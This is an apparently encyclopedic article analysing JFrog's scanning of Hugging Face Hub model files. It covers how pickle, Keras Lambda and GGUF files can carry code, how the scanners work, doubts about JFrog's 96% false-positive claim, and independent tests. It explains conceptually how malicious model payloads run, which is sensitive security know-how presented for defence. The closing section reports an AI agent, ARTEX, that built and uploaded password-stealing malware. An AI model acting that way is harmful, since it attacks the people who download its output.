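# JFrog's partnership with Hugging Face to scan models on the Hub

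## How the partnership works and what its terms are

Hugging Face runs the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing machine learning models and datasets. Anyone can upload a model, and anyone can download most models and run them on their own computer. JFrog is a Nasdaq-listed company whose products help businesses store, check and distribute the software packages they depend on. On 4 March 2025 the two companies announced that JFrog's scanner would check the model files on the Hub for malicious code, and that Hugging Face would show the results beside those of the scanners it already used. JFrog (2025) said in the press release that its scanner removes more than 96% of the false alarms other scanners raise, and that it had found 25 malicious models the others had missed.

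### Why a model file can carry code

A model file stores a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that makes up most of the model. Loading numbers alone carries little risk, but several popular formats also hold other content.

The best known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in sequence when someone loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call that function with arguments stored in the file. Ordinary models saved with PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, rely on these instructions to restore their weights. An attacker can use the same kinds of instructions to import Python's "eval" function, which runs text as code, and pass it a line that downloads malware. That line runs as soon as the victim loads the file.

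Keras and TensorFlow, two related libraries, have a different weak point, the Lambda layer. They build a model out of layers that each do some calculation, and a Lambda layer lets the developer write that calculation as arbitrary Python code. Many legitimate models contain one. *JFrog and Hugging Face Join Forces to Expose Malicious ML Models* (JFrog, 2025), a blog post published the same day as the press release, explains that the saved model stores this code as compiled bytecode in a text encoding, so people can't read it just by opening the file. The code runs on loading or during prediction, depending on how the model is built. JFrog also warns that an attacker's code can run during prediction in models saved as GGUF, a format widely used for running language models on one's own computer.

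Harmless files contain code too, so a scanner can flag a harmless file as dangerous (a false positive) or pass a malicious one as harmless (a false negative). False negatives cause the direct damage, but JFrog focuses heavily on false positives in its pitch, arguing that people who see warnings on ordinary models every day stop reading them.

### The scanners on the Hub

JFrog joined a line of scanners that has since grown longer. In order of arrival, with the two oldest together:

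- ClamAV is an open-source antivirus engine that looks for known malware. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, it runs on every file in a repository each time the owner commits a change. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, says that it now also detects code that would run on loading in common model formats.
- Picklescan is an open-source tool that Hugging Face built with Microsoft. It lists the functions a pickle file would import and flags the risky ones.
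- Guardian, the commercial scanner of the company Protect AI, came to the Hub in October 2024. It looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats, and draws on reports from outside researchers who hunt for flaws in return for bounties.
- JFrog's scanner followed in March 2025. It extracts the code from a model file, decompiles it and tries to establish what the code does.
- VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines, arrived on 23 October 2025. As VirusTotal (2025) announced in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal*, its result on the Hub links to a public report on the file. The Hub only looks up the file's hash, a kind of fingerprint, in VirusTotal's database, so a file that VirusTotal has never analysed gets no result.

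JFrog's partnership follows the pattern set by Guardian, Protect AI's scanner. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes alerts on the Hub's pages, with fuller reports in a database that Protect AI runs.

### How JFrog came to the Hub

In 2023 JFrog added the management and security of machine learning models to its platform. Asaf Karas, chief technology officer of its security division, says its work with Hugging Face began that year. The relationship became news in early 2024 through JFrog's report *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog had built a scanner for PyTorch and Keras models, run it on the Hub and found about 100 models with some malicious function. Some of them could give an attacker lasting access to the computer of anyone who loaded them.

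Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024) quotes a statement that that count excludes false positives. But according to another news report, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, most of the models appeared to be benign proofs of concept from researchers or curious users, and JFrog put the number of "truly malicious" ones at 10. Both statements can hold if JFrog counted every model whose hidden code worked, whatever the uploader intended. Any figure for false alarms on the Hub depends on whether such test models count as false alarms.

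JFrog's chief executive, Shlomi Ben Haim, said on the earnings call of 8 May 2025 that Hugging Face had approached JFrog for help in securing all 1.5 million of its open models (MarketBeat, *JFrog Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). A month later, Jeff Schreiner, JFrog's head of investor relations, said that Hugging Face did so because another company, which he did not name, had been checking the Hub and had told it that more than 80% of the models were malicious (*JFrog at Bank of America Global Technology Conference*, 2025). He said that Hugging Face then asked JFrog to look, and JFrog judged the alarms false.

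Schreiner was speaking without preparation, and the 80% can hardly refer to the whole Hub. JFrog's March 2025 blog post counted a little over 28,000 models labelled "suspicious", about 2% of 1.5 million. A Hugging Face staff member who posts as mcpotato put the matter more mildly, writing on 6 March 2025 that the new scanner was "aimed at reducing alert fatigue". In the press release, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, talked about the growing number of people who might want to attack the platform and did not mention alarms raised by another company.

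### From upload to verdict

According to JFrog's *Malicious Package Detection*, the Hub notifies JFrog when someone uploads or changes a model, using a webhook (an automatic message from one online service to another). Another JFrog documentation page, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, describes automatic scans every few hours, so the webhook may queue a file rather than start a scan at once. Both pages describe how findings reach Xray, the scanning product JFrog sells. The verdicts on the Hub presumably come by the same route.

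JFrog's scanner identifies a file's type from its first bytes and extension. The documentation lists pickle and several formats built on it, the main PyTorch extensions, TensorFlow's SavedModel, Keras's older H5 format, Paddle and GGUF. It does not list ONNX or the newer ".keras" format, although the blog post says the scanner tries to detect attacks in both. If the scanner finds code that would run on loading, a second stage checks whether it is malicious.

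For software packages in general, JFrog turns its findings into a score. It automatically adds packages with very high scores to its list of malicious software within two to four hours of upload. A human researcher reviews those with fairly high scores, and a decision can take one to three days. JFrog treats packages with low scores as safe. Hugging Face is among the sources covered in this documentation, but it is unclear from the text whether JFrog scores models in exactly the same way.

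The result then appears in the Hub's "File Security Scans" panel, which has a line for each scanner. JFrog's line shows its verdict, such as "No issue" or "Unsafe", and links to its Model Threats website, where JFrog explains the type of threat. The site also covers possible threats that JFrog investigated and dismissed. The Hub combines all the scanners' verdicts into one final label for the file, which may differ from JFrog's verdict. JFrog warns customers in its documentation that Hugging Face may flag a model that JFrog clears, or clear one that JFrog flags.

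The panel appears in *42-eicar-street*, a repository by mcpotato that Hugging Face uses for demonstrations. The repository contains a 66-byte pickle file, danger.dat, whose only import is "eval". On a version of the file's page that predates JFrog's verdicts, the antivirus badge reads "No virus", while the list of pickle imports shows "eval". These results are consistent because the file contains no known malware but does import a function that can run any code. Hugging Face uses the same file to illustrate both Protect AI's and JFrog's reports.

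The repository takes its name from another file in it, which the Hub labels "Unsafe". This file is a copy of a standard test file that contains no virus but that antivirus programs treat as one, so the label is, strictly speaking, a deliberate false positive. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to check the smoke detector.

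Someone who downloads a model soon after its release may well get it before JFrog has scanned it, although the press release says that JFrog will scan each model before anyone downloads it. Hugging Face tells users that a file without a malware badge may still be waiting for its scan, which can take a few minutes, or that the scan may have failed. JFrog's own times are hours or days. Hugging Face's pages on scanning describe badges and warnings but do not mention holding a file back until the results are in.

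### What users see, and what JFrog sells

The press release promised a prominent "JFrog Certified" checkmark to show developers which models are safer to use. JFrog's blog post of the same day describes the security panel but does not mention the checkmark. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog does not mention it either, and says that JFrog scans model files and the Hub shows the results. This suggests that users get a scan verdict instead of the checkmark.

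A certificate suggests that somebody vouches for the model, while a clean verdict means only that one scanner found nothing. In TechTarget's *JFrog integrates with Hugging Face, Nvidia; intros JFrog ML*, Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked whether JFrog would accept liability if a "JFrog Certified" model later proved to be malicious. The press release contains no such guarantee. Its legal notice, which is standard for a listed company, includes the expected gain in safety among the forward-looking statements that may not come true.

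A visitor to the Hub pays nothing for JFrog's verdict or for the explanation behind the link. Other parts of the service belong to JFrog's paid platform:

- JFrog Catalog shows the decompiled code on which JFrog based its verdict. JFrog offers a free trial.
- JFrog Curation blocks the download of models that JFrog considers high-risk. It is an optional extra for some of JFrog's enterprise subscriptions.
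- Customers with a licence for JFrog AI Catalog, an extension of Curation, can scan models of their own. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* describes this feature as a beta version.

The free service only reports threats, so users who want enforcement need the paid one. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that Hugging Face mostly flags dangerous models rather than removing them. Hugging Face leaves it to a repository's owner to delete a suspicious file. The Hub shows JFrog's verdict and the type of threat, but outsiders who want to check the evidence for a particular file have to sign up with JFrog or take the file apart themselves.

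### Payment, exclusivity and duration

Neither company has published a contract, and the press release gives no financial terms. JFrog's chief financial officer, Ed Grabscheid, told the Bank of America conference in June 2025 that "it's not a monetized relationship", though he and Schreiner spoke of indirect benefits. JFrog's customers can download models from the Hub through Artifactory, JFrog's system for storing software, and cloud customers who use more than their contracts cover pay extra. Grabscheid said that Hugging Face was one of the three package types whose use had grown most in the first quarter of 2025, along with Docker and Python packages. Schreiner suggested that some of this traffic might come from customers who now felt safer using the Hub. That is possible, but the companies announced the partnership with less than four weeks left in the quarter, and Grabscheid attributed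 the growth to experiments with AI.

The business section of JFrog's annual report for 2025 describes the partnership, under AI Catalog, as a way for customers to adopt models from the Hub while keeping control over security and compliance. The section does not mention a price, an end date or exclusive rights.

In practice, Hugging Face does not work exclusively with JFrog. Guardian stayed on the Hub when JFrog arrived, and VirusTotal joined seven months later. On its *Third-party scanner* page about Protect AI, Hugging Face invites other security companies to get in touch if they want to provide scan results. The companies have not disclosed how long the partnership will last, but Hugging Face's documentation still listed JFrog, alongside Protect AI, in July 2026.

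## JFrog's own evidence for fewer false alarms

JFrog argued that the Hub needed another scanner because most of the existing warnings were wrong. It published its evidence in the press release and the longer blog post on the day of the announcement. The evidence is a description of the method, three example models and a few totals.

### How the scanner reaches a verdict

The process that JFrog describes in the blog post comes down to five steps:

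1. The scanner looks for embedded code, meaning anything in the model that a computer could run. It also checks the configuration files that come with a model, since attackers can hide code there too.
2. It extracts the code and decompiles it. For a pickle file, this means rewriting the file's instructions as lines of Python. For a Lambda layer, it means turning compiled bytecode back into something a person can read.
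3. It puts the result into a standard form. JFrog explains little about this form, but its example records each hold a line of code, the line's position and the name that drew attention to it.
4. It judges how the code uses each function.
5. It discards the harmless cases and reports the rest.

JFrog says that many other tools stop after the first step and raise an alarm just because a file contains code or mentions a function attackers like to use.

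This matters most for functions that have both innocent and dangerous uses. JFrog's main example is getattr, a standard Python function that takes an object and a name and returns whatever the object holds under that name. It is routinely used to get a calculation from part of a neural network, but it can also get a function from Python's operating system module that runs any command on the computer. A scanner that only searches for the word "getattr" has to flag both kinds of file or neither.

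JFrog's *PyTorch model using getattr maliciously* describes how the company distinguishes safe uses of getattr from malicious ones. The scanner checks which attribute the code accesses, looks for unexpected or dangerous calls, and tries to rule out any way for the code to run arbitrary commands. If a use of getattr passes these checks, JFrog classes it as safe. JFrog's press release also mentions "deep data flow analysis", which normally means tracing where a program's values come from and where they end up. None of these documents contains the detailed rules, so outsiders have to judge the method by its results.

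The scanner still relies on lists of risky names. In the blog post, the record for a model that other scanners had passed has the tag "dangerous_imports", as does the record for a false alarm. In its December 2025 post *PyTorch Users at Risk*, JFrog defends "a well-maintained blacklist" backed by researchers as the right balance between security and efficient development. JFrog's method therefore seems to add a second check to whatever a list flags, and a function missing from the list may never reach that check.

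JFrog's criticism of its competitors is also too broad when it says that traditional scanners mark a model as suspicious once they find a Lambda layer, "without any regard to the code inside". Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, does distinguish between Lambda layers. The security company Palo Alto Networks now hosts Protect AI's database of findings, and its *Understanding Model Threats* defines a category for Keras models with a Lambda layer in which Guardian found no malicious code. Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models* shows that on 12 November 2024, almost four months before JFrog's post, Guardian gave two separate verdicts in a single repository, "Suspicious" for a Lambda layer that could run code and "Unsafe" for code it had detected in one.

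When a Lambda layer looks clean, Guardian still warns the user, while JFrog aims to clear the file. Guardian also raises an issue for any layer whose name is not among Keras's standard ones, according to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT KERAS 301*. The nearest category in JFrog's *Machine Learning Model Threat Categories* covers only custom layers that call malicious functions.

Protect AI argues that inspecting code is not enough because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocuous, so it treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent". It says that Guardian warned Hub users about models affected by a serious flaw in Keras before the flaw became public, although Protect AI's own bounty hunters had reported the flaw to it. JFrog's approach should give users fewer warnings to review, but a step designed to clear harmless files could also clear a malicious one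 that the scanner misreads.

### Three published cases

JFrog's example of a false alarm is a pickle file whose uploader wrote in the file name that the model is benign and any detection is a false positive. One of the more than 8,600 lines of decompiled code uses getattr to fetch "forward", the function an object-detection model uses to process an image. JFrog reports that the relevant scanners on the Hub flagged the file as unsafe because of getattr, although the code only refers to a function within the model.

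JFrog says an unknown third party uploaded the file. It is evidently a test and belongs to the ScanMe repository that Guardian scanned in November 2024. Protect AI's *ScanMe / Models* from that month lists files such as "eval.pkl" and "eval_lambda.h5", named after Python's eval function. The benign file is not on the list, so the uploader probably added it later. It is still a fair test, because ordinary machine learning libraries use getattr in similar ways. JFrog says "many" of the false alarms it found came from getattr, but doesn't say what proportion.

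The next example is a model called transfo-xl, which other scanners passed as safe. When someone loads it, the model uses a function from Hugging Face's Transformers library to download and load a second model, "reuse", which contains the malicious code. JFrog says its scanner catches the suspicious import in the first model, and that its paid product, Curation, would block the download of the second.

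This model is also a demonstration, listed in Zhou's (2024) *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms* among those for a conference talk. Peng Zhou, a security researcher at Shanghai University, uploaded both models. Hugging Face's *reuse* shows that by July 2024 the Hub had marked a file in the second model as unsafe. But JFrog is right to call this case a false negative, because that warning was of little use to someone who had looked only at the first model, which fetches the second automatically.

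The last example, vgg16_light, is an image classifier with a Lambda layer that opens the Windows calculator. Researchers often open a calculator to prove that they could have run any command. Hugging Face's *vgg16_light* shows that the Hub marked the file only as "Suspicious". JFrog calls this a false negative as well, because it expects users to ignore that label. If the label came from Guardian, Guardian may have inspected the layer without recognising the command, which would be a different mistake from the one JFrog describes.

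JFrog very probably made this model itself. It comes from an account called MustEr, and in its 2024 report on malicious models, JFrog says its own research team made another of the account's uploads. The history in Protect AI's *MustEr / gpt2-elite*, which covers a third model from the account, includes a change by a David Cohen, which is also the name of a JFrog researcher. JFrog's *David Cohen, Sr Security Researcher* lists the March 2025 blog post among that researcher's articles. In its current documentation, JFrog gives gpt2-elite as an example of a malicious model that its product found.

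Security companies routinely test scanners on samples they made themselves. However, JFrog does not mention in the blog post that the account is its own, and it writes that vgg16_light contains "clear malicious intent". A year earlier, JFrog had called similar code, which opened the calculator on a Mac, "unharmful" in a caption.

None of the three published cases involves a known attacker. They are good evidence that scanners can make these mistakes, but they can't show how often. None of them is a harmless Lambda layer, a kind of file that outside researchers have since used to test scanners.

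### What the 96% measures

JFrog has stated its best-known figure in two ways that mean different things. In the body of the blog post, JFrog says it analysed all the models on the Hub that pickle scanning had flagged as "unsafe" and found that more than 96% were false positives. That figure describes the accuracy of the old warnings. In the press release, JFrog says its scanner "eliminates more than 96% of false positives produced by other scanners", which describes how well the new scanner works. The blog post's introduction and conclusion also contain versions of this second claim.

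Suppose, for example, that the older scanners have flagged 1,000 models, of which 960 are harmless and 40 are malicious. Then 96% of the warnings are false before JFrog's scanner runs. If JFrog's scanner clears 96% of the harmless models, about 38 false alarms remain alongside the 40 real threats, so a warning still has an almost even chance of being false. If it clears all 960, only the 40 correct warnings remain.

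Both calculations assume that the scanner flags all 40 malicious models. JFrog gives no figure for how often the scanner misses one. Without that figure, even eliminating every false alarm would prove little, because a scanner that marked every file as safe would also produce no false alarms.

The most likely reason the numbers match is that JFrog made one measurement and described it twice. In that case, JFrog would have run its scanner on the flagged models and counted the more than 96% that it cleared as false positives. Because the scanner's own results would have determined which alarms were false, it would appear to have removed all of them. JFrog's researchers may have checked the results by hand, but the company does not say whether they did, or on how many models.

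The press release also makes the claim sound broader than the analysis in the blog post, because it refers to "other scanners" in general, while the analysis covers models that pickle scanning had flagged. For TensorFlow models, JFrog reports false positives and "a lot of" false negatives but gives no percentages.

To check the 96%, an outsider would first need to know how many models JFrog examined, but JFrog hasn't given the number. Neither the announcement nor the Model Threats site lists those models. On the site, JFrog describes 13 types of threat but doesn't name or count the models it found. The Hub shows a verdict for each file, but the current verdicts don't reliably show which models carried a warning in March 2025.

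JFrog also does not name anyone outside the company who judged whether the models were harmless. Hugging Face says in its documentation that code in model files is not always malicious and that JFrog built its scanner to reduce false positives, but it gives no figure of its own.

Like JFrog's 2024 count of malicious models, the 96% figure also depends on whether researchers' test models count as harmless, and JFrog is inconsistent about this. It counted its own model that opens a calculator as malicious. But according to its documentation, its verification system is particularly good at clearing false positives "that may arise from high-quality research". If that includes demonstrations by security researchers, some of the models behind the 96% may contain working attacks that do nothing worse than open a calculator.

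### The 25 "zero-day" models and the 28,000 suspicious ones

JFrog also says in the press release that its analysis found 25 "zero-day" malicious models on the Hub. It uses the term to mean that no other scanner available for the Hub had identified the model as malicious, "based on our evaluation". "Zero-day" usually refers to a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the developers know about it.

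In the announcement, JFrog does not name the 25 models, say how many it searched to find them, or explain how it compared the scanners. The claim about these models would have been much easier to document than the 96% figure, because JFrog could have listed their names and readers could have looked up the other scanners' results themselves.

The wording also doesn't make clear whether the Hub had marked some of the 25 as "Suspicious". JFrog called vgg16_light a false negative despite that label, so it may have counted other models the same way. It's also unclear whether the 25 include researchers' demonstrations or JFrog's own uploads. The older scanners had left users in real danger if these were live attacks, but if they were mostly tests, the immediate harm was probably small, though they still point to gaps an attacker could use. Either way, the number can't show how many malicious models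 JFrog's scanner also missed.

JFrog's figure of more than 28,000 "suspicious" models counts labels that the Hub already displayed. JFrog uses it to argue that the label had lost its meaning, and shows a legitimate model that carried the label and had 3 million downloads a month. The example is strong because a needless warning on such a popular model can reach many people. But JFrog does not say how many of the 28,000 it examined or how many were harmless. The figure appears in a passage about Lambda layers, though JFrog doesn't say that all of these models have one.

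The 96% figure applies to models that pickle scanning had flagged as "unsafe", so it can't fill this gap. Multiplying it by 28,000 to get almost 27,000 false alarms would be a mistake.

### Comparing Protect AI's figures

Protect AI published its own totals a few weeks later. By 1 April 2025, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories on the Hub and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or nearly seven per affected model.

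The two companies were counting different things, so these totals are not directly comparable with JFrog's, which look far smaller. An issue is a single finding, and one model can have several. Palo Alto Networks shows that Guardian found five types of issue in the ScanMe test repository alone. A model can also appear several times among the 4.47 million versions if its owner has changed it. The 51,700 affected models are a running total that includes "unsafe" as well as "suspicious" models, whereas JFrog's 28,000 were those labelled "suspicious" at one particular time.

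Even if both companies counted in the same units, their totals would not show which scanner is more accurate. Protect AI's policy is to warn about any code that can run, whatever it does, so its total includes harmless Lambda layers. JFrog would call those warnings false positives. Most of the 51,700 models could therefore be harmless and Protect AI's figure would still be correct. A fair comparison would require running both scanners on the same files, after a third party had decided which ones were malicious.

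In May 2026, The Next Web (2026) wrote that the problem of malicious models on the Hub had "scaled", then gave Protect AI's count of 352,000 issues and JFrog's count of more than 100 models that could run arbitrary code. JFrog's count dates from early 2024 and leaves out what the company considered false positives. Protect AI's includes every warning its scanner had raised by April 2025, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show that the number of malicious models grew.

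## Independent studies of the scanners on the Hub

Researchers at Politecnico di Milano ran both scanners on the same set of only 11 files for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). They made the files themselves, so they knew which ones were malicious. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded the files to the Hub and recorded every scanner's verdict. They first posted the study in September 2025, six months after JFrog's scanner arrived, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted it for 2026.

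### The upload test

The test grew out of a search for flaws in software that loads models. The researchers found six, three in Keras and three in Skops, a library for sharing models made with the machine learning toolkit scikit-learn. Each flaw could let an attacker run code on the computer of someone who loads a malicious file. The researchers uploaded one demonstration file per flaw and added five Keras files for comparison: one with a malicious Lambda layer, two with a Lambda layer that does nothing, and two with no Lambda layer.

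That makes seven malicious files and four harmless ones. Each malicious file opens a command shell, a program that can give the computer almost any instruction. The researchers did not disguise the files, and they ran the test several weeks after the flaws became public, so the scanners faced known attacks in plain form. The results were:

| File | JFrog | Guardian | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
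| Malicious: Keras exploit A (.keras) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious: Keras exploit B (.keras) | Stuck in queue | Suspicious | None |
| Malicious: Lambda layer (H5) | Unsafe | Blank | Unsafe |
| Malicious: Lambda layer (.keras) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Malicious: Skops exploit A | Not a model | No issue | Safe |
| Malicious: Skops exploit B | Not a model | No issue | Safe |
| Malicious: pickle | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
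| Harmless: Lambda layer (H5) | Unsafe | Suspicious | Unsafe |
| Harmless: Lambda layer (.keras) | Unsafe | Suspicious | Unsafe |
| Harmless: no Lambda layer (H5) | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Harmless: no Lambda layer (.keras) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

JFrog flagged three of the seven malicious files, passed one and gave no usable verdict on the other three. Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, also flagged three, two as "Unsafe" and one as "Suspicious". It passed three others and returned a blank for the last. The pickle was the only malicious file that both scanners flagged. Together they flagged five of the seven, which supports using more than one scanner.

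The Hub's two oldest scanners flagged none of the 11 files. ClamAV, the antivirus engine, reported "No issue" for all of them. Picklescan classified them all as "not a pickle", but one was a pickle, which it misclassified because of the file's extension.

JFrog's clearest miss was Keras exploit A, which it examined and passed. Guardian had an advantage because Protect AI had already updated it, and Hugging Face had named this flaw as an example of what the update could detect. But the flaw was public, so JFrog could have prepared for it too. JFrog's Model Threats website now has a category that seems to match this file, and JFrog says there that it analyses every model in the newer Keras format for such code. It is unclear whether JFrog added the category before or after the test.

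JFrog never returned a verdict on Keras exploit B. The researchers uploaded it to the same repository at the same time as the other files, but it stayed in the queue, even after they uploaded it again. JFrog knew about this kind of weakness, because one of its researchers, Andrey Polkovnichenko, had independently reported part of it. The service failed in this case, but the test doesn't show whether the scanner would have recognised the attack.

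No scanner on the Hub supported Skops, even though Hugging Face introduced the format in 2022 and promotes it as a secure way to share models. JFrog's scanner labeled Skops files "not a model", which hints that it did not examine them, whereas Guardian reported "No issue", which looks like a clean result. Skops is still missing from JFrog's format lists for its on-demand scanner and for Xray, its paid scanning product.

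### Harmless Lambda layers

JFrog marked both files with harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe", although it had criticised other scanners for flagging Lambda layers regardless of the code inside. Its report wrongly described the layers as "containing malicious code". Guardian gave the same two files the milder verdict "Suspicious".

The scanner's error is hard to reconcile with JFrog's account of decompiling and examining such layers, because a layer that does nothing should be among the easiest to clear. The researchers do not explain the error, and an outsider can't tell whether the decompiling failed, the scanner skipped it, or the rules were too broad.

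The mistake also makes two of JFrog's three catches weak evidence that its scanner can tell malicious code from harmless code. The scanner marked all four of the plain Lambda files "Unsafe", two malicious and two harmless. A scanner that flagged every Lambda layer, regardless of its code, would have produced the same four verdicts. The catches were still useful to anyone who might have downloaded those files.

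Digregorio and colleagues count Guardian's two "Suspicious" verdicts on harmless files as false positives. But both came from the category that Palo Alto Networks defines for Lambda layers in which Guardian found nothing malicious. By that definition the verdicts were correct, though not very helpful.

Guardian put Keras exploit B in the same category, so it detected the layer but not the attack. It reported "No issue" for the malicious Lambda layer in the .keras file, although its policy is to warn about any such layer.

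### How the Hub combines the verdicts

A visitor who doesn't open the security panel sees only the final label. Digregorio and colleagues found that this label is the most severe verdict from any scanner. If one scanner reports "No issue" and another reports "Unsafe", the file is labeled "Unsafe".

The final label is the most severe result from any scanner, with "Unsafe" ranked above "Suspicious" and "Suspicious" above "No issue". Adding a scanner can therefore make the label more severe or leave it unchanged, but can't make it less severe. A new scanner can catch threats that the others missed, but it can't clear another scanner's false alarm, however accurate it is.

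This is a serious limitation for JFrog, whose main selling point was fewer false alarms. In the earlier example, 960 of the 1,000 flagged models are harmless. Even if JFrog correctly cleared all 960, each would keep its warning. Only people who open the panel, find JFrog's result and trust it over the scanner that raised the alarm would benefit. Customers who use JFrog's paid product to block downloads are better off, since that product acts on JFrog's own findings.

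The rule had both good and bad effects on the 11 test files. Without JFrog's verdicts, the two malicious Lambda files would probably have been labeled "Safe", because no other scanner flagged them. JFrog's scanner changed both labels to "Unsafe". But it also raised the two harmless Lambda files from "Suspicious" to "Unsafe", making a needless warning stronger. Because JFrog's verdict on Keras exploit B never arrived, the Hub did not compute a final label for that file, and Guardian's "Suspicious" verdict appeared only in the panel. For the other six files, JFrog's verdict did not change the label.

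Researchers at eBay observed the same effect with other scanners. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source tools on synthetic pickle and PyTorch files, which they sorted into groups of related files. ModelAudit detected all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. ModelScan correctly cleared 40 of those 60, but when the researchers counted a group as flagged if any tool flagged it, combining the two tools still produced all 60 false alarms.

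Lan and colleagues also measure how often a scanner is right separately from how often it reaches a decision. ModelScan was right about all 67 groups it judged, but it failed to judge another 68 whose correct answer the researchers knew. In the Milan test, JFrog gave a usable verdict on four of the seven malicious files and was right about three of those four, so a user who downloaded all seven would have been warned by JFrog about only three.

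The Hub may no longer use the same rule. Hugging Face's documentation, as of July 2026, says that a single unsafe file triggers a warning for the whole repository, but it does not explain how the Hub combines several verdicts on one file. JFrog warns customers that the Hub may clear a model that JFrog flags. Under the rule, that should be impossible once JFrog's finding has reached the Hub, so either some findings arrive late or not at all, or the Hub doesn't always follow the rule.

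Hugging Face also added VirusTotal to the Hub's scanners in October 2025, after the Milan researchers had first posted their study. VirusTotal says it uses Picklescan and ModelScan, among other tools, to check model files. If its results count towards the final label, they may well repeat some of the older scanners' false alarms.

### Do users trust the scanners?

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared machine learning models before. Of those 53, 39 (74%) said they would be more comfortable loading a shared model if it came from a hub such as Hugging Face, which uses several security scanners.

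The researchers recruited the survey's participants through social media and direct contact, and they describe the findings as indicative rather than representative. Only nine of the 53 participants gave cybersecurity as their main field. The researchers hid the survey's focus on security from participants, but this question mentions both a well-known site and its scanners, so some people may have been responding to Hugging Face's reputation. The study's statistical tests concern other questions, about safety settings in Keras and PyTorch.

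Respondents also reported how they would feel, which may differ from what they would do. The survey had no questions about whether they open the security panel or compare the scanners' verdicts, so it can't show how many users would benefit from JFrog's separate line. Still, if most practitioners find scanning reassuring, the "Safe" label on the two Skops exploits is worrying, because no scanner on the Hub could properly check those files.

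### What the studies show about the 96% figure

The Milan test shows that JFrog's scanner misjudged specific files, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate. The scanner wrongly flagged two of four harmless files, a share that may not hold for harmless models in general, or even for those with Lambda layers. The researchers chose the files to probe weak points, and the two harmless Lambda files are the same model in different formats. Their Lambda layer does nothing, so it may also differ from the ones people use in practice.

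The test also provides no way to check JFrog's claim about 96% of false alarms, because the only pickle file in the test was malicious. The claim concerned models that pickle scanning had flagged as unsafe. To check it, researchers would need JFrog's verdicts on a large set of harmless pickle files that other scanners had flagged.

In *DITTO* (October 2026), Qin, Li and colleagues looked at popular repositories created on the Hub between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle scanning results for 8,859 files. The Hub's scan had labelled 5,840 of them safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that they were harmless.

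Most of the 21 were versions of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images, and they used Python's getattr function for ordinary purposes. JFrog had given nearly the same example of a false alarm. The study therefore supports JFrog's complaint about the older warnings and shows that such warnings still appeared after JFrog's scanner joined the Hub.

It does not confirm the figure of 96%, though. Even if the 21 files were a random sample, finding no malicious ones among them would show only that at least about 87% of warnings are false alarms, at 95% confidence. The files are also not a random sample. Malicious models seldom become popular, so warnings on popular models are more likely to be false than warnings on the Hub as a whole.

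Qin and colleagues also ran Picklescan on a larger set of harmless files, most of which had no valid scan result on the Hub. It wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 files it managed to scan, or about 25%. This figure is the share of harmless files that triggered a warning, whereas JFrog's 96% was the share of warnings that were false. Either can be high while the other is low, depending on how many malicious files there are.

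The researchers then tested their own scanner, DITTO, which follows how a pickle file uses each risky function and evaluates the result with a language model. On their benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones. Picklescan also caught every malicious file it could scan, but flagged nearly 29% of the harmless ones. These results support JFrog's general approach, but they come from DITTO's developers, who did not include JFrog's scanner in the comparison.

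In one test, a smaller language model, GPT-4.1-nano, made DITTO's final judgement. False alarms fell from seven to three, but the scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The missed files were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. A scanner can thus reduce its false alarms partly by treating researchers' test attacks as harmless, and it is an open question whether this affects JFrog's own count.

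### JFrog's response and later tests

Before publishing, Digregorio and colleagues sent their paper to Google, Keras, Hugging Face and Skops. They do not list JFrog or Protect AI among the recipients. JFrog's current documentation on detecting malicious models does not mention the test or a change in how the scanner treats harmless Lambda layers. Hugging Face's page on JFrog did not mention either in July 2026.

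JFrog may have fixed some of the faults since. The Milan researchers have published the test files, or the scripts that generate them, so JFrog or anyone else with Hugging Face's permission could repeat the test fairly easily. A new run would show whether the scanner now clears the harmless Lambda layers, but measuring how often it makes such mistakes would require a much larger and more varied set of files.

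Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report in *ShadowPickle* that neither JFrog's scanner on the Hub nor Guardian flagged any of their new malicious samples.

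## Malicious models found since, and how the partnership was received

Researchers made the samples in those tests. Attackers have also uploaded working malware to the Hub, and two cases from November 2026 show how the Hub's scanning performs outside tests.

### The AI agent's models

On 24 November 2026 JFrog's researchers reported that a new account on the Hub had published a fake language model that steals passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises their report, "The Agent That Robbed Itself". JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out cyberattacks, had built, uploaded and tested the model. ARTEX was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

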